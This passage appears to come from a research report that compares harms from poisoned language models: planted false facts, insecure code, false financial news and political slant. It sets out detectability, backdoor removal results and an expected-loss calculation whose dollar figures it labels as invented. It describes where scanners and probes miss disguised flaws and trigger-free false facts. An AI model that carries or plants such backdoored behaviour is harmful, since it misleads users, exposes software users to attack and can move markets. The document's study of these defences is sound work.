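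Breaking news often has no reference to check it against yet. The lack of a second source may mean that a report is false or only that it is new. Waiting resolves the doubt, but a trader who waits an hour may lose the advantage of acting early. Anyone can check old news, such as a report of last year's interest-rate rise, like any other fact.

A slanted opinion may never have a reference to check it against, because every sentence in it can be defensible. A tester can only look for a pattern, for example by asking the same questions about politicians from different parties and comparing the tone of many answers. A reader who sees one answer cannot detect the pattern. Even with such a comparison, people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and real differences between two politicians can justify different answers.

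### Who is harmed, how soon and for how long

The damage depends on what happens after the output leaves the model.

| | False fact | Insecure code | False news or slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on it? | The user, or a program that uses the answer | A developer accepts the flaw; an attacker exploits it later | Traders and trading agents for news; readers and voters for slant |
| Does anyone check first? | Rarely, if the claim is plausible | Often in companies with code review and scanners, rarely when people work alone | Some traders wait for a second source; readers of slant have little to check |
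| How many are hit together? | Usually one user at a time | Everyone who uses the finished program | Possibly a whole market for news; readers one by one for slant |
| How soon does the harm show? | When the mistake has consequences, if anyone connects them | Often months later, or never | Within minutes for prices; perhaps never for slant |
| Can someone undo it? | A correction is easy, but a wrong medical decision may not be reversible | Developers can fix the program, but can't recover stolen data | Prices can recover, but completed trades usually stand; opinions are hard to trace |

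Retraining a code assistant does not fix programs that already contain flawed code it wrote. Someone has to find and fix each program, and the company may not know which users accepted the bad code. For a false fact, retraining on the truth may correct the model's direct answer but leave errors in tasks that depend on the fact, as happened with the capital cities.

Specialised methods can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models its developers tested. How well such methods work may depend on the behaviour the backdoor triggers.

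Hughes and colleagues deleted attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, from poisoned models. Deleting half of them cut the success rate of a backdoor that disabled refusals from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept around three-quarters of their exam scores. Deletion worked much worse on planted negative sentiment. With 90% of the heads deleted, the models scored no better than chance on the exam, but the judging model still rated 61% to 81% of their answers as strongly negative. Text from a model this damaged is hard to judge, but the result suggests that slant may be more spread out inside a model than the disabling of refusals.

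### The damage from 10,000 requests

A simple product brings detection and damage together:

expected loss = relevant requests × poisoned-output rate × share acted on × loss per act

A *relevant request* is one that could produce the harmful output, such as a question about the false fact or a request for the kind of code the attacker targeted. The *poisoned-output rate* is the share of these requests that do produce it. The *share acted on* is the share of harmful outputs that get past every check and influence what someone does. The *loss per act* is the average damage each time that happens.

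The ratings attack by Hillel and colleagues is the best source of rates because it used a similar method for all three harms. The calculation needs results from open-ended tests, since users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. In earlier user tests of poisoned code assistants, developers accepted 70% to 90% of the poisoned code from a ChatGPT-like tool, which provides the share acted on for code. No study has measured the loss per act, so all the dollar amounts below are invented.

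| | False fact | Insecure code | False financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant requests | 10,000 (invented) | 10,000 (invented) | 10,000 (invented) |
| Poisoned-output rate | 16% (measured) | 60% (measured) | 1% (invented) |
| Share acted on | 20% (invented) | 80% (middle of measured range) | 10% (invented) |
| Loss per act | $50 (invented) | $20 (invented) | $5,000 (invented) |
| Harmful acts | 320 | 4,800 | 10 |
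| Expected loss | $16,000 | $96,000 | $50,000 |

The $20 for code comes from two invented numbers, an exploitation rate of one in 1,000 accepted flaws and a loss of $20,000 per successful attack. At that rate, about five of the 4,800 flaws would lead to a loss. The $5,000 for news represents the loss from a bad trade.

In this example, false news does 250 times as much damage per act as insecure code, but only about half as much in total. False news rarely appears in the model's answers, and few people act on it when it does. Insecure code appears in most answers and developers usually accept it, so the small average loss adds up.

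Reaching the 16% rate for false facts took 25 times as many poisoned ratings as reaching the 60% rate for insecure code, so false facts would be even further behind at equal effort. But the 60% includes any insecure code that the model would have written without poisoning, so the extra damage from the attack is less than $96,000 by an unknown amount.

The rate for false facts could also change if the poisoned data entered training by a different route. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, models trained on the false bushfire posts claimed in 42% of their answers that people had been arrested for arson. The claim was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, where it appeared in seven of nine answers and in none from the comparison models. A rate of 42% would raise the total for false facts to about $42,000, which would still be the lowest total.

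Small changes to the 1% rate used for news can reorder the table. That rate stands in for an effect too small to show up in the experiments at ordinary amounts of poison. A rate of 2% would put news first, with a total of $100,000, and 0.3% would put it last, with $15,000. In forced-choice tests, the attack raised the rate of false headlines by 47 percentage points. If that increase carried over to ordinary questions, the total would be $2.35 million.

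The loss per act is still the most important unknown, and for code it depends mainly on how often someone exploits a planted flaw. If attackers exploited one flaw in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the total for code would fall to $9,600, and code would rank last instead of first. If an attacker planted the flaw to target a particular company and knew where to find it, one in 10 might be more realistic, and the total would be $9.6 million. Researchers could measure the poisoned-output rate for news with a larger open-ended test, but they can't measure exploitation this way because it depends on attackers and on programs already in use.

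Comparing attacks over equal numbers of requests also hides a large difference in how common those requests are. Far more people ask for code that contacts a server than ask about an obscure invented animal. A trigger further reduces the number of requests that can set off the attack. If one request in 1,000 contained the trigger, an assistant would need to receive 10 million requests of the right kind to get 10,000 that contained it.

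The product also assumes that each act causes the same loss no matter how many people act. This is reasonable for false facts but not for a market. In the simulation of trading agents, 100 agents almost never caused a crash and 300 always did. Average losses can therefore understate the danger of news that reaches many agents at once.

This calculation doesn't work for slanted output. The models that Hughes and colleagues trained to criticise Musk did so in 55% to 100% of answers about him, depending on the model. The paper's comparison rate of 0% to 3% comes from prompts that didn't mention him, so it doesn't show how often an unpoisoned model would be negative about him. Nobody knows how many readers such answers persuade, and there is also no agreed monetary value for a changed opinion or vote.

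### The three kinds side by side

The table separates false news from slant because the two forms of socially consequential output have almost opposite profiles.

| Kind of harm | Detectability | Damage | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge injection | Hard to filter from data. Trigger scanners can't find a trigger-free false fact, and probes often miss plausible ones. Easy to check in the output if a reference exists and someone looks. | Usually limited to people who rely on the fact. Can be severe in medicine. | Strong that models can learn false facts. Mixed on whether the facts survive post-training or change decisions. |
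| Code-pattern modification | Scanners can find undisguised flaws in the data and the output. Trigger reconstruction works in some cases. Disguised flaws are much harder to find. | Often delayed. One flaw can expose everyone who uses a program, but many flaws may never be exploited. | Strongest for harmful output in open-ended tests, though mostly from small or older models. Little evidence on exploitation. |
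| Socially consequential output: false news | Hard to check while the news is breaking, easier once reliable sources respond. | Potentially large and sudden if many traders or agents act together. | Strong that false news can move markets. Weak that a poisoned model can cause this. |
| Socially consequential output: slant | Hard to filter, and no single answer proves it. Testers need many comparisons and have to suspect the right subject. | Gradual, widespread and hard to measure or reverse. | Good that fine-tuning can produce slanted answers. Almost none on how they affect readers. |
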